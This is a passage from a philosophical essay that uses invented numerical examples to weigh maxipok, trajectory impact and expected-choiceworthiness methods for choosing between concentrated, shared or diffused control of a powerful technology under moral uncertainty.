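55 + 35q under Concentrate, 66 + 22q under Share, and 75 + 9q under Diffuse.

Diffuse is best when q is below about 69%, Concentrate when it is above about 85%, and Share in between. Maxipok can therefore lead to a middle course, but only for someone who is fairly sure, though not too sure, that permanent rule is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the view that the regime is certainly a moderate loss, which many people probably hold.

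Bostrom's writing gives some support to each side. He listed a world government that no uprising could remove among the possible existential disasters, but in an appendix to the same paper he described a disaster that only such a government might prevent. Among many competing groups, those that spend resources on things people value but that don't help them compete, such as play, would lose ground to those that spend everything on growth. A society could protect what it values by taxing the pure competitors, but it would then fall behind societies that didn't. Bostrom suggested that the only way out may be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. If he is right, this slow erosion could remove part of the 75% under Diffuse. Even if the tolerable regime counts as a catastrophe, Share overtakes Diffuse once the erosion removes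 more than 9 of those 75 points, assuming that Share itself avoids it. For Concentrate to overtake Diffuse, the erosion would have to remove more than 20.

### Weighing survival against quality

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi replace the yes-or-no sorting with a sum that counts both the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the quality of the future that follows. The gain in expected value from an action x, compared with a baseline b in which people waste the time or money under their control, is

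gain = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they take it and avoid catastrophe. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline, and a catastrophe has a value of zero. MacAskill and Assadi divide the action's total change in expected value, PxKx − PbKb, into two parts. Existential impact, (Px − Pb) × Kb, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. Trajectory impact, Px × (Kx − Kb), is the gain from making a surviving civilization better.

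The strong world government described earlier is an example of this calculation. It removes a 1% risk of extinction but reduces all later value by 5%. If the future without such a government is worth 100 when humanity survives, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 100 and Kx is 95.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- Total: −4

Forming the government lowers expected value from 99 to 95. A follower of maxipok would form it anyway, because a 5% loss is not drastic and the risk of extinction disappears.

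The sum also gives a general condition. An action beats the baseline when PxKx > PbKb, and if these quantities are all positive, that is the same as

Kx / Kb > Pb / Px.

Kx / Kb is the share of the future's value that the action keeps. Concentrating control is therefore worthwhile only if that share is greater than the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action divided by the chance with it. The world government keeps 95% but would need to keep more than 99%. If the risk of extinction were 10% and the government again removed all of it, keeping 90% would be enough to break even. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the total existential risk below 25%. If a world government could cut a risk of that size to 15%, it would have to keep more than 75/85, or about 88%, of the future's value. So only people who expect very high risks can consistently accept a good deal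 of damage to the quality of the future. Nobody knows how to estimate the share that a world government would really keep.

The running example shows another advantage of this sum over maxipok. On the survival view, choosing Concentrate over Diffuse gains 6.3 points. Splitting that gain requires an entry for the catastrophes themselves, because the cruel regime is worth −50 on this view, not zero.

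| Source of the gain | Tolerable regime counts as acceptable | Tolerable regime counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Existential impact | +5.2 | −17.3 |
| Trajectory impact | +3.1 | +4.8 |
| Change in the value of catastrophes | −2.0 | +18.8 |
| Total | +6.3 | +6.3 |

The total is the same however one classifies the regime. But the classification changes whether the existential impact is positive, and someone who follows maxipok acts only on that.

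### Whether futures are nearly all or nothing

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best. In a 2013 reply to Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that human-originating life will almost certainly make either almost no difference or a very large difference to the value of the universe, and that no action can produce a future in between. If people can shift probability from the worthless group to the valuable one, and differences within each group are small, then trajectory impact is always slight, and nearly all the value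 of any very good action must come from reducing existential risk.

The running example deliberately violates Dichotomy, since on the survival view disorder scores 50 points and the tolerable regime 80. A believer in Dichotomy would say these middling values are a mistake, because a permanent regime must turn out either excellent or nearly worthless.

#### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. A civilization that starts by achieving 1% of what is possible might still reach 90% as its people work out what is valuable and act on it.

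If future technology makes people immensely rich, even weak moral motives could end up directing most of the universe's resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gets a satisfaction of 100 × ln(x) from spending x dollars on herself and 0.001 × y from spending y dollars on doing good. The next dollar she spends on herself adds 100/x, which falls below 0.001 once x passes 100,000, so she spends everything beyond that on doing good. If she has 10 billion dollars, she gives away 99.999% of it, even though she cares very little about morality.

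MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never fade. A person may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. One person who wants to be the richest alive will stop once he is, but if many people want it, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. People can also be sincerely wrong about what is good, and spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favourite god.

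The spending argument also depends on how many people hold the resources. It assumes that people with no wish to do good are rare, which is much more reassuring with a million owners than with one. A sole ruler may be the exception, especially if power attracts sadists and psychopaths. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind. A defender of convergence can answer that people who want to do whatever is right, and not only to promote some fixed cause, would come to agree if they pooled their evidence, but a ruler can refuse to pool his. Convergence is therefore hardest to believe in under Concentrate, where a follower of maxipok needs something like it to be confident that the tolerable regime is acceptable.

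#### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good the future can be and most surviving civilizations would come close to it. On such a view, the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is everyone's total wellbeing and f always rises with W but never passes some maximum. Take f to be tanh, which levels off at 1. If a free civilization would reach W = 6, in some unit, and a permanent regime only W = 3, their values are 0.99999 and 0.995, so almost nothing is lost under the regime. But if the free civilization would reach only W = 1, halving its wellbeing lowers the value from 0.76 to 0.46. This defence works only if the maximum is low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it, but high enough that the world today is still far below it, since otherwise survival would add little value.

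Many people find a ceiling on value natural. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up that world for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But with a ceiling, how much good an act does would depend, oddly, on how much wellbeing there is elsewhere, including in ancient societies and on distant planets. If the universe already contains vast numbers of happy aliens, everything humans can do changes W by only a tiny fraction. Value is almost linear in W over so small a change, so someone who accepts the ceiling would make nearly the same choices as someone who thinks value has no limit, and the support for Dichotomy would disappear.

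A limit on how bad a future can be is much harder to believe in than a limit on how good it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the solar system's resources are used to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making such a place ten times as large seems to make it roughly ten times as bad, however large it was to begin with. If value has a ceiling and no floor, futures can differ enormously in how bad they are, and Dichotomy fails. Survival may even be worse than extinction in expectation. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If the happy world of a hundred billion people is already near the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, and a chance of that future greater than one in 10²² is enough to make survival the worse option. Few people would act on this calculation, but it counts against maxipok.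 In the running example, someone who held this view would worry mainly about cruel permanent regimes, and would prefer Diffuse for much the same reason as a holder of the suffering view.

#### Many owners of the future

Even if good values are as powerful as defenders of Dichotomy hope, different groups might divide the future. Suppose groups with good values hold 30% of the star systems and the rest produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 30% of the best possible one, which is neither near zero nor near the maximum. Small changes could also affect the division. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, raising the good groups' share from 30% to 31% adds 0.9 points of expected value, while cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.3. A one-point change in ownership is hardly drastic, so the larger gain does not come from reducing existential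 risk. MacAskill and Assadi think this objection also defeats a defence of Dichotomy based on the claim that the best uses of resources are far more valuable than all others, since some groups may adopt those uses and others may not.

One reply is that there could be so many groups that their differences average out. Every future in which humanity survives would then be worth about the same, and the main task would be to survive. This is true of chance differences between groups, but the average still depends on which values were common when people began to settle space, and policy could affect that.

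The number of owners also affects how close the world comes to Dichotomy. Suppose that each owner independently has a 30% chance of using resources well. With one owner, there is a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of a worthless one. With a hundred equal owners, the expected value is the same, but the future would usually achieve between about 20% and 40% of the best. Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. But if an acceptable future is one that achieves at least a tenth of the best, it is almost certain with a hundred owners and has a 30% chance with one. The difference would be smaller if owners copied one another's values.

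### How much room there is for improvement

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses a simpler version of the same sum. He multiplies the probability of surviving, S, by the value of the future if humanity survives, F, as a share of the best that is feasible. Surviving here means avoiding any near-total loss of value this century, including permanent disempowerment by AI. Solving every problem of survival gains (1 − S) × F, and solving every problem of flourishing gains S × (1 − F). The ratio between them is

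S × (1 − F) / ((1 − S) × F).

With the earlier figures of 80% for survival and 10% for flourishing, perfecting the surviving future gains 36 times as much as ending all risk to survival. With 95% and 5%, it gains 361 times as much. If humanity is 99% likely to survive and the surviving future will be only 1% as good as it could be, ending all risk to survival gains 0.01% of the best feasible future, while perfecting the surviving one gains about 98%, which is 9,801 times as much. But for someone who puts survival at 40% and flourishing at 80%, perfecting the surviving future gains only a sixth as much as ending all risk to survival.

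The figure for F seems less gloomy once one knows that it is measured against the best feasible future. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define this as what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of the cases they think possible. A pleasant world without poverty or war could fall far short of that, but whether it does is uncertain, and the whole ratio depends on it. The ratio also measures only how much there is to gain. MacAskill doubts how much anyone can do about the far future, so he claims only that work on flourishing is roughly as high a priority as work on survival.

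Because the model multiplies S by F, only proportional changes matter in a choice between policies, so the 9,801 is not an argument against concentrated control. Raising survival from 80% to 88% while lowering flourishing from 10% to 9% leaves the product almost unchanged, at 7.9% instead of 8%. A low F matters if one policy would remove the chance of raising it. Suppose that an open civilization has a 90% chance of staying at a tenth of its potential and a 10% chance of reaching nine tenths, for an average of 18%. A regime that froze civilization at a tenth would make no difference in 90% of cases, but it would keep only 10/18, or 56%, of the expected value. By the condition above, it would have to multiply the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 1.8, for example from 50% to 90%. If the open civilization had only a 1% chance of improving, the regime would keep about 93%, and a rise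 from 84% to 91% would be enough. So people who are pessimistic about what free societies will make of the future have less reason to fear a lock-in that preserves the present.

MacAskill, drawing on the economist Philip Trammell, adds that survival is a little less valuable than it seems. A world that narrowly avoids extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated and vulnerable, so the futures that a safety policy rescues are probably worse than average. If the world government in the earlier case did no harm to freedom, but the 1% of futures it rescued were worth only 50 points, it would gain 0.5 points instead of 1. The same consideration should reduce the credit that a single controller gets for preventing extinction, unless its control also fixes the bad coordination, which supporters of world government would say is its purpose.

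### Replies on behalf of maxipok

Some longtermists think that MacAskill and Assadi attack a position few people held. MacAskill and Assadi define maxipok precisely, as the claim that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. But people who use maxipok as a rule of thumb expect it to fail sometimes, and the sensible test is whether they do better with it than with other rules they might realistically adopt. One case of a harmful world government can't show that they would do worse. On this view, the precise version also forces defenders of maxipok to rely on a stricter form of Dichotomy than they need.

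Bostrom's 2002 paper supports this reply. His 2003 paper supports it much less, because "priority number one, two, three and four" doesn't sound like a rule of thumb, though he addressed it to standard utilitarians. The reply is also right that the critics have not shown that their alternative works better. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that longtermists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. These include the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of space, and part of the work would be postponing irreversible decisions. It is unclear whether people could pick the right challenges and push them in the right direction.

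Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, while a plan to improve the future's values would raise the question of whose values. This is an advantage for a treaty against engineered pandemics, for example, but it disappears when the proposed safety measure is a single controller, because the parties would have to agree on who that controller is.

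A reader of *Against Maxipok* raised the separate problem that nobody knows which actions reduce existential risk. Slowing AI down might do so, and so might racing ahead before less careful developers catch up. This uncertainty affects every method that uses probabilities, but it is worse for maxipok when the options are close. If the tolerable regime counts as acceptable, Concentrate leads Share by only 2 points, so it would fall behind if a sole controller's recklessness added 3 points of extinction risk.

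The most interesting defence of maxipok replaces Dichotomy with a weaker claim, that most permanent arrangements that move civilization away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Such arrangements would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people who follow maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The world government that makes the future exactly 5% worse would then be a rare exception, and following maxipok would usually lead to good choices. But anyone who accepts this defence has reason to count most permanent regimes as catastrophes, including comfortable ones. In the running example, the chance of an acceptable outcome is then 75% under Diffuse and 55% under Concentrate, so maxipok favours Diffuse. Concentrate would have the better chance only if the risk of extinction under Diffuse were above 35% instead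 of 15%, with the increase taken from the probability of the good open future.

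## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An official who follows maxipok has to file permanent rule as either acceptable or catastrophic. She may instead believe that it is probably a moderate loss and possibly a grave one. The most widely discussed rule for acting on such a belief is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, she takes its choiceworthiness on every moral theory she finds credible, multiplies each figure by her credence in the theory, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. In symbols, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

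EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …,

where C(T₁) is her credence in the first theory, CW₁(A) is how choiceworthy A is on that theory, and the sum runs over all the theories.

For Devon, the fish curry has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15, and the tofu curry has 5. Under this rule he should buy the tofu, although he thinks it 75% likely that the fish is the better choice. *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* adds that people can use the rule without numbers. Clara thinks utilitarianism is probably right, but she also finds plausible a theory on which lying is deeply wrong. If a lie would do only slightly more good than harm, she can decide against it because she would be risking a serious wrong for a small gain.

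### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The main argument for the rule is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard method for factual uncertainty is to maximise expected value, which decision theorists usually call expected utility. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that moral uncertainty calls for the same treatment because the subject matter of an uncertain claim makes no difference anywhere else. For example, people use the same arithmetic for claims about biology and the weather.

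A person can reasonably assign probabilities to moral theories, even though a true moral theory is presumably true necessarily rather than by chance. The same holds in mathematics. Whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 isn't a matter of chance, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is sure that eating an animal is wrong if the animal is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a factual matter, or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt required different decision rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat.

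The rule also handles a case where following one's favourite theory goes badly wrong. A doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne alive with a welfare of 50, or Charlotte with a welfare of 100, and the other patient would die. Half a vial each would leave both alive with a welfare of 49. Susan has 50% credence that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 50% that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting it has 73.5. Splitting is plainly the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is not the best option, since it falls slightly short of the best on both theories.

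MacAskill and Ord leave open how much risk a person should accept. If a risk-averse rule like Buchak's is right for factual uncertainty, they would use it for moral uncertainty too.

### Objections to the analogy

The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that moral uncertainty should affect what people do at all, and he tests the analogy on a case where only a man's own interests are at stake. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, but he gives a little credence to the idea that seeing beautiful things is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. If he gives up nothing by visiting, the rule favours going. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking home. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit takes time he could enjoy more elsewhere. If two routes home took equally long and only one passed great architecture,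 they think Bob should take that one. They seem right about the routes, but so little is at stake that intuitions about Bob can't count for much either way.

Other critics find the rule too demanding. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries who don't give a large part of their income to the very poor do something as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Under the rule, someone who gives this view any credence and sees nothing wrong with giving seems bound to give. MacAskill and Ord answer that most people who reject Singer's view also see some reason to spend the money on themselves or their families, so the size of the credence matters. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. On their rough comparison, a person with at least 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and one with less than 1% may not have to. This answers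 the objection that any credence is enough, but many people will still balk at having to give away much of their income because of a 10% credence.

The rule also fits badly with theories that include their own view of risk. Some people think it is wrong to gamble with humanity's survival even at favourable odds. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose splitting such a view into a moral part, which assigns values to outcomes, and a part about rational choice, which they would replace with expected value. Someone who holds the view could fairly object that this discards part of what she believes.

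Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, raises a more radical objection, arguing that on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and every method for deciding under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If Côté is right, rival methods have problems too, so the argument gives more reason to distrust any precise answer than to switch methods.

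The analogy is weakest on the source of the values. A doctor who doesn't know which disease her patient has still values his life on the same scale whatever the disease, whereas a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true is uncertain about the scale itself. MacAskill and Ord accept that the rule works only when theories supply comparable quantities, and they defend it only for those cases.

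### Threshold credences in the running example

To apply the rule to the choice between Concentrate, Diffuse and Share, take the survival view and the self-rule view alone. The table of invented values didn't assume that 100 points on one view are worth 100 on the other, and the rule needs some such assumption. Suppose, then, that the gap between extinction at 0 and a good open future at 100 is equally large on both views. Let p be an official's credence in the survival view, with the rest in the self-rule view. The expected choiceworthiness is

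40.5 + 37.5p for Concentrate, 62.2 + 9.5p for Diffuse, and 53.6 + 23p for Share.

| Credence in the survival view | Concentrate | Diffuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.3 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| 70% | 66.8 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| 95% | 76.1 | 71.2 | 75.5 |

If Concentrate and Diffuse are the only options, Concentrate has the higher expected choiceworthiness only when p is above 77.5%. The threshold is this high because the two options differ by 21.7 points on the self-rule view but only 6.3 points on the survival view, so the survival view needs about 3.4 times as much credence to outweigh the self-rule view.

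Once Share is available, Diffuse has the highest expected choiceworthiness when p is below 63.7%, Share between 63.7% and 90.3%, and Concentrate above that. An official who is 80% sure of the survival view should therefore choose Share, though she would choose Concentrate if Diffuse were the only alternative. The upper threshold is so high because Share scores only 1.4 points lower than Concentrate on the survival view and 13.1 points higher on the self-rule view.

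Risk aversion raises the threshold for Concentrate further. Suppose the official applies the squared-probability rule to her uncertainty between the views. Every option scores lower on the self-rule view, so that view is always the worst case, and p² replaces p. Diffuse then wins when p is up to about 80%, and Concentrate wins only when p is above 95%.

### Why a middle option sometimes wins

The rule doesn't favour compromise as such, but a diagram shows when it leads to one. Each option is a point, with its value on the self-rule view on the horizontal axis and its value on the survival view on the vertical axis. Concentrate is at (40.5, 78.0), Diffuse at (62.2, 71.7) and Share at (53.6, 76.6). For any given p, options with the same expected choiceworthiness lie on a straight line with a slope of −(1 − p)/p. The best option is the last point that such a line touches as it slides up and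 to the right.

With only the two extremes on the diagram, the last point is Diffuse when p is low and the line is steep, and Concentrate when p is high and the line is flat. When p is 77.5%, the line passes through both. A middle option can be the last point only if it lies above the line that joins the extremes. Share does, because its height is 76.6 and the joining line's height at the same horizontal position is 74.2. If Share scored 74 on the survival view instead, no credence would make it the best option, although it would still be second best on both views.

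Each point on the joining line also represents a lottery between Concentrate and Diffuse. A government that drew lots, with a 40% chance of choosing Concentrate and a 60% chance of choosing Diffuse, would score about 53.6 on the self-rule view and 74.2 on the survival view. So a middle option has to do better than such a lottery.

In the example, Share does better because its invented probabilities are slightly better than the average of Concentrate's and Diffuse's. That average is a 52.5% chance of a good open future, 12.5% of disorder, 22% of a tolerable regime, 3% of a cruel one and 10% of extinction. Share has the same chances of extinction and a tolerable regime, but its chance of the good future is 1.5 points higher, and its combined chance of disorder or a cruel regime is 1.5 points lower. Without this difference, Share would equal the average and could at most tie with both extremes,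 at 77.5%. The case for hedging therefore depends on the factual claim that a few projects under outside checks would turn out better than halfway between a monopoly and open access. Someone who thinks the checks would fail, or that several projects would race one another, has no reason to hedge, however unsure she is about morality.

### Putting two theories on one scale

Intertheoretic comparison means putting the values of two moral theories on one scale. The sums above are meaningless without it, and there is a serious argument that it is impossible. A view's numbers represent only how it ranks gambles. On the survival view, the tolerable regime scores 80 because it is exactly as good as an 80% chance of a good open future and a 20% chance of extinction. Multiplying all of the view's values by seven would not change how it ranks any gambles. So if a moral theory consists only of such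 rankings, its unit is arbitrary, and a point on one theory cannot be compared with a point on another.

Mara's vote on the AI treaty depends on which outcome is assumed to be equally bad on both of the views she considers, even though her credences and the facts stay the same. She has 60% credence in Ines's view that extinction is 50 times as bad as the tolerable regime, and 40% in Tomas's view that it is 3 times as bad. The treaty makes extinction 2 percentage points less likely and the regime 15 points more likely. If extinction is equally bad on both views, at 100 points, the treaty gains 1.7 points on Ines's view and loses 3 on Tomas's. Mara's total is 0.6 × 1.7 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.18, so she votes against. If the regime is equally bad on both views instead, at 1 point, the treaty gains 0.85 on Ines's view and loses 0.09 on Tomas's. The total is then about +0.47, so she votes in favour.

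MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem between utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a view that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories hold that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but linking them through this rule gives different exchange rates in different cases. If the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, and a drug gives people nine more years, then one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units for 16-year-olds and about 17 for 64-year-olds.

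Other comparisons between moral theories look easy. MacAskill and Ord imagine a version of utilitarianism that counts everybody's wellbeing except Richard Nixon's. It obviously values everyone else's wellbeing as much as ordinary utilitarianism does, and it would be perverse to deny that the two can be compared. More realistic pairs of theories differ only over whether animals count, or how much people owe to the distant poor.

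The survival and self-rule views resemble these easy pairs. Both give 100 to a good open future, 50 to disorder and 0 to extinction, and they differ only over the two permanent regimes. That is a good reason to use the shared scale, but not proof that it is right. Someone could instead see the self-rule view as the survival view with self-government added as a further good, which would make a free future worth more on the self-rule view. If every value on that view counted double, Diffuse would win up to 78%, and Concentrate only above 95%.

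A person's other beliefs can sometimes fix the exchange rate between moral views. Suppose an official also gives some credence to a mixed view on which both survival and self-government matter, and she knows how she would trade one against the other if the mixed view were true. She can use that trade-off to compare the two purer views. Someone who thinks the two goods could never be weighed against each other, even if both mattered, cannot make the comparison this way.

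The suffering view doesn't fit on this scale. It ranks extinction first and a good open future one point lower, so setting extinction at 0 and the good future at 100 would reverse its ranking. Its −1000 for a cruel regime means only that the regime is a thousand times as far below extinction as the good future is. The −1000 could be replaced by −1 or −1,000,000 if the other values changed in proportion. If the view's values were multiplied by a large enough number before being added to those of the other two views, they would decide every choice.

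### Normalising theories that don't compare

When no exchange rate exists, an official can still normalise, which means rescaling each theory by a fixed rule so that all of them have a comparable influence. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this only for theories that can't be compared. They don't think it shows how much is at stake on each theory, and they have a good reason. Suppose that a woman who counted only human wellbeing comes to believe that animals count too. In their example, this raises the total value of the world from 100 to 500. If she normalised both views to the same range, she would have to conclude that human lives are worth only a fifth of what she used to think, although she has changed her mind only about animals.

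#### By range

Range normalisation scores each theory's worst option 0 and its best option 1. On the survival view, Diffuse scores 0, Share 0.78 and Concentrate 1. On the self-rule view, Concentrate scores 0, Share 0.60 and Diffuse 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart defended this method as a principle of equity among moral theories, comparable to giving each voter one vote regardless of how strongly they feel. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that equalising the gap between the best option and the average one would be just as even-handed.

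Range normalisation also ignores everything between the two ends of a theory's range. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose upper and lower limits on value are very far apart, and 1% in a theory on which all lies are absolutely wrong and nothing is worse than lying. If she equalises the ranges over all possible options, lying becomes as bad on the second theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the first. She then must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

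#### By distance from a zero point or an average

Another method sets a neutral outcome at zero and rescales each theory so that its best option lies the same distance above zero. The aim is for each theory's best achievable result to count equally. With extinction as zero, the best options score 78.0 on the survival view and 62.2 on the self-rule view, so the method increases the self-rule values by about a quarter. But it requires an outcome that is neutral on every theory. On the suffering view, all three options score below extinction, so there is no distance above zero to equalise.

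Scaling each theory by the distance from its average option to its best avoids the need for a neutral outcome. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to any theory on which most options are nearly as good as the best and a few are terrible. The distance is small on such a theory, and the method stretches it to match the others. Using the distance from the average option to the worst instead gives too much weight to theories on which most options are nearly as bad as the worst and a few are excellent.

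Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving each theory the same total number of points to spread over the options. An option's points are its value on the theory, multiplied by that total and divided by the sum of the theory's values. Leicht aims to give theories equal influence while letting some put more at stake than others, which is hard to do with the other methods. In the example, the result depends heavily on the zero point. Diffuse wins up to 72% with extinction at zero, but only up to 36% with each view's worst option at zero. The values can't be negative, so anyone who includes the suffering view has to move its zero point, and the method doesn't determine how far.

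#### By variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Normalising by variance means subtracting each theory's mean from its values and dividing the results by its standard deviation. Over the three options, the survival view has a mean of 75.4 and a standard deviation of 2.7, and the self-rule view has a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 8.9.

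| Option | Survival view, normalised | Self-rule view, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0.95 | −1.30 |
| Diffuse | −1.38 | 1.13 |
| Share | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Diffuse now wins when p is below about 35%, Share between 35% and 74%, and Concentrate above that.

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that variance is the measure that gives theories "equal say". The first is that a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any decision, so a theory's influence plausibly depends on its distance from the nearest such theory. If each theory is a point in space, with one coordinate for each option, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its coordinates, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

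The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote decides an election. If someone has no idea how her credence will be divided among theories, a slight increase in her credence in one theory might change her choice, and on that theory the change would be an improvement. Normalising by variance makes the expected improvement the same for every theory. Both arguments show that normalising by variance is a principled way to be neutral between theories, but not that neutrality is the right aim when one theory really does have more at stake.

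The table compares the thresholds that each method produces for the survival and self-rule views.

| Method | Diffuse wins below | Concentrate wins above |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, extinction 0 and good future 100 | 64% | 90% |
| Equal distance from extinction to the best option | 69% | 92% |
| Equal range | 34% | 73% |
| Equal distance from the average to the best option | 31% | 70% |
| Equal variance | 35% | 74% |

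The methods that measure from extinction keep most of the difference in stakes between the views. The other three remove it, so the survival view, which has less at stake in this choice, gains influence and both thresholds fall. The range in which Share wins also widens, from about 27 percentage points to 39 under equal variance. Share lies above the line joining the two extremes however the views are rescaled, so it wins over some range of credences under every method.

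A drawback of normalising is that the scores no longer reflect how much is at stake on each view. If new defences made extinction very unlikely under all three options, the options might differ only a hundredth as much on the survival view, yet their normalised scores would be exactly the same as before. An official using those scores would still give the survival view full weight in a choice that hardly affected survival.

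### Adding or removing an option

On a shared scale, adding an option never changes how the existing options compare with one another. When scores are normalised over the available options, adding one can change those comparisons, because it changes the mean and the spread.

An official with 60% credence in the survival view who normalises by variance chooses Share when all three options are available. If a treaty bans open access and so rules out Diffuse, she switches to Concentrate, even though she would not have chosen Diffuse. She switches because normalising over two options makes the gap between them the same size on both views, so she always chooses the option favoured by the view with more credence. On the shared scale, an official with the same credence would choose Diffuse from the three options and Share once Diffuse was ruled out, since Concentrate beats Share only above 90.3%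 credence in the survival view.

Adding a bad option can matter just as much. Suppose someone proposes a reckless policy with a 20% chance of a good open future, a 20% chance of disorder and a 60% chance of extinction. Both views score it at 30, far below Diffuse, and no one would choose it. Yet it increases the spread of values about sevenfold on the survival view and by less than half on the self-rule view. The survival view therefore loses influence, and Diffuse now wins up to a 74% credence in that view instead of 35%. Anyone who draws up the list of options could exploit this. Splitting an option into several versions does less harm here. If ten candidates for sole controller each count as a separate option, the thresholds under equal variance move only to 31% and 71%. MacAskill and colleagues would prevent even this shift by weighting the options so that the ten versions together count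 as much as the original.

A further problem is that a series of two-way choices can go in a circle, because normalising over two options always favours the side with more credence. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, whose credence is split almost evenly among three theories. She trades option A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse copy of A. Theories with about two thirds of her credence favour each trade, but she ends up with something worse than A on all three theories. MacAskill and Ord use the case against the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right, but variance normalisation amounts to that rule when there are only two options. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person who foresees the whole series can avoid ending up worse off. The views in the running example can't produce such a circle, because all of them rank Share in the middle.

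An official could avoid these effects by normalising over every conceivable option instead of the ones at hand. MacAskill and colleagues lean against this, without much confidence, because nobody can survey every conceivable option or say how much weight each should have. A rough substitute in the example is to normalise over the five outcomes, weighted equally. Diffuse then wins up to about 59% and Concentrate above about 88%, close to the thresholds on the shared scale. Adding or removing a policy would not change those figures, but dividing disorder into small and large wars would.

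## When one theory's stakes decide the answer

Expected choiceworthiness gives an official a sensible compromise between the survival view and the self-rule view when the stakes are similar under both. If the stakes are thousands of times higher under one view, that view can decide her choice even though she thinks it is almost certainly false. Philosophers call a method fanatical when it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh a near certainty of a more modest one.

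### How a 1% credence can decide

Suppose an official has 99% credence in the survival view and 1% in the suffering view, and has to choose between Concentrate and Diffuse. The suffering view has no natural place on the scale of the other views, so she must pick a multiplier, k, for its values. Concentrate is 6.3 points better on the survival view, and Diffuse is 40.5 × k points better on the suffering view. Diffuse has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

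0.01 × 40.5 × k > 0.99 × 6.3,

that is, when k is above about 15.4. At that multiplier a cruel permanent regime is 15,400 points worse than extinction, while a good open future on the survival view is 100 points better than extinction. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would probably find even that figure too low.

High stakes can also favour Concentrate, if the survival view has them. An official with 99% credence in the self-rule view and 1% in the survival view should prefer Concentrate to Diffuse if she multiplies the survival view's values by more than about 341. Huemer's million-year future holds 12,500 times as many people as are alive today. If she measured the survival view's stakes by all those lives and the self-rule view's by today's citizens alone, her multiplier would be well above 341, though it is hard to see why the self-rule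 view's stakes should exclude future citizens.

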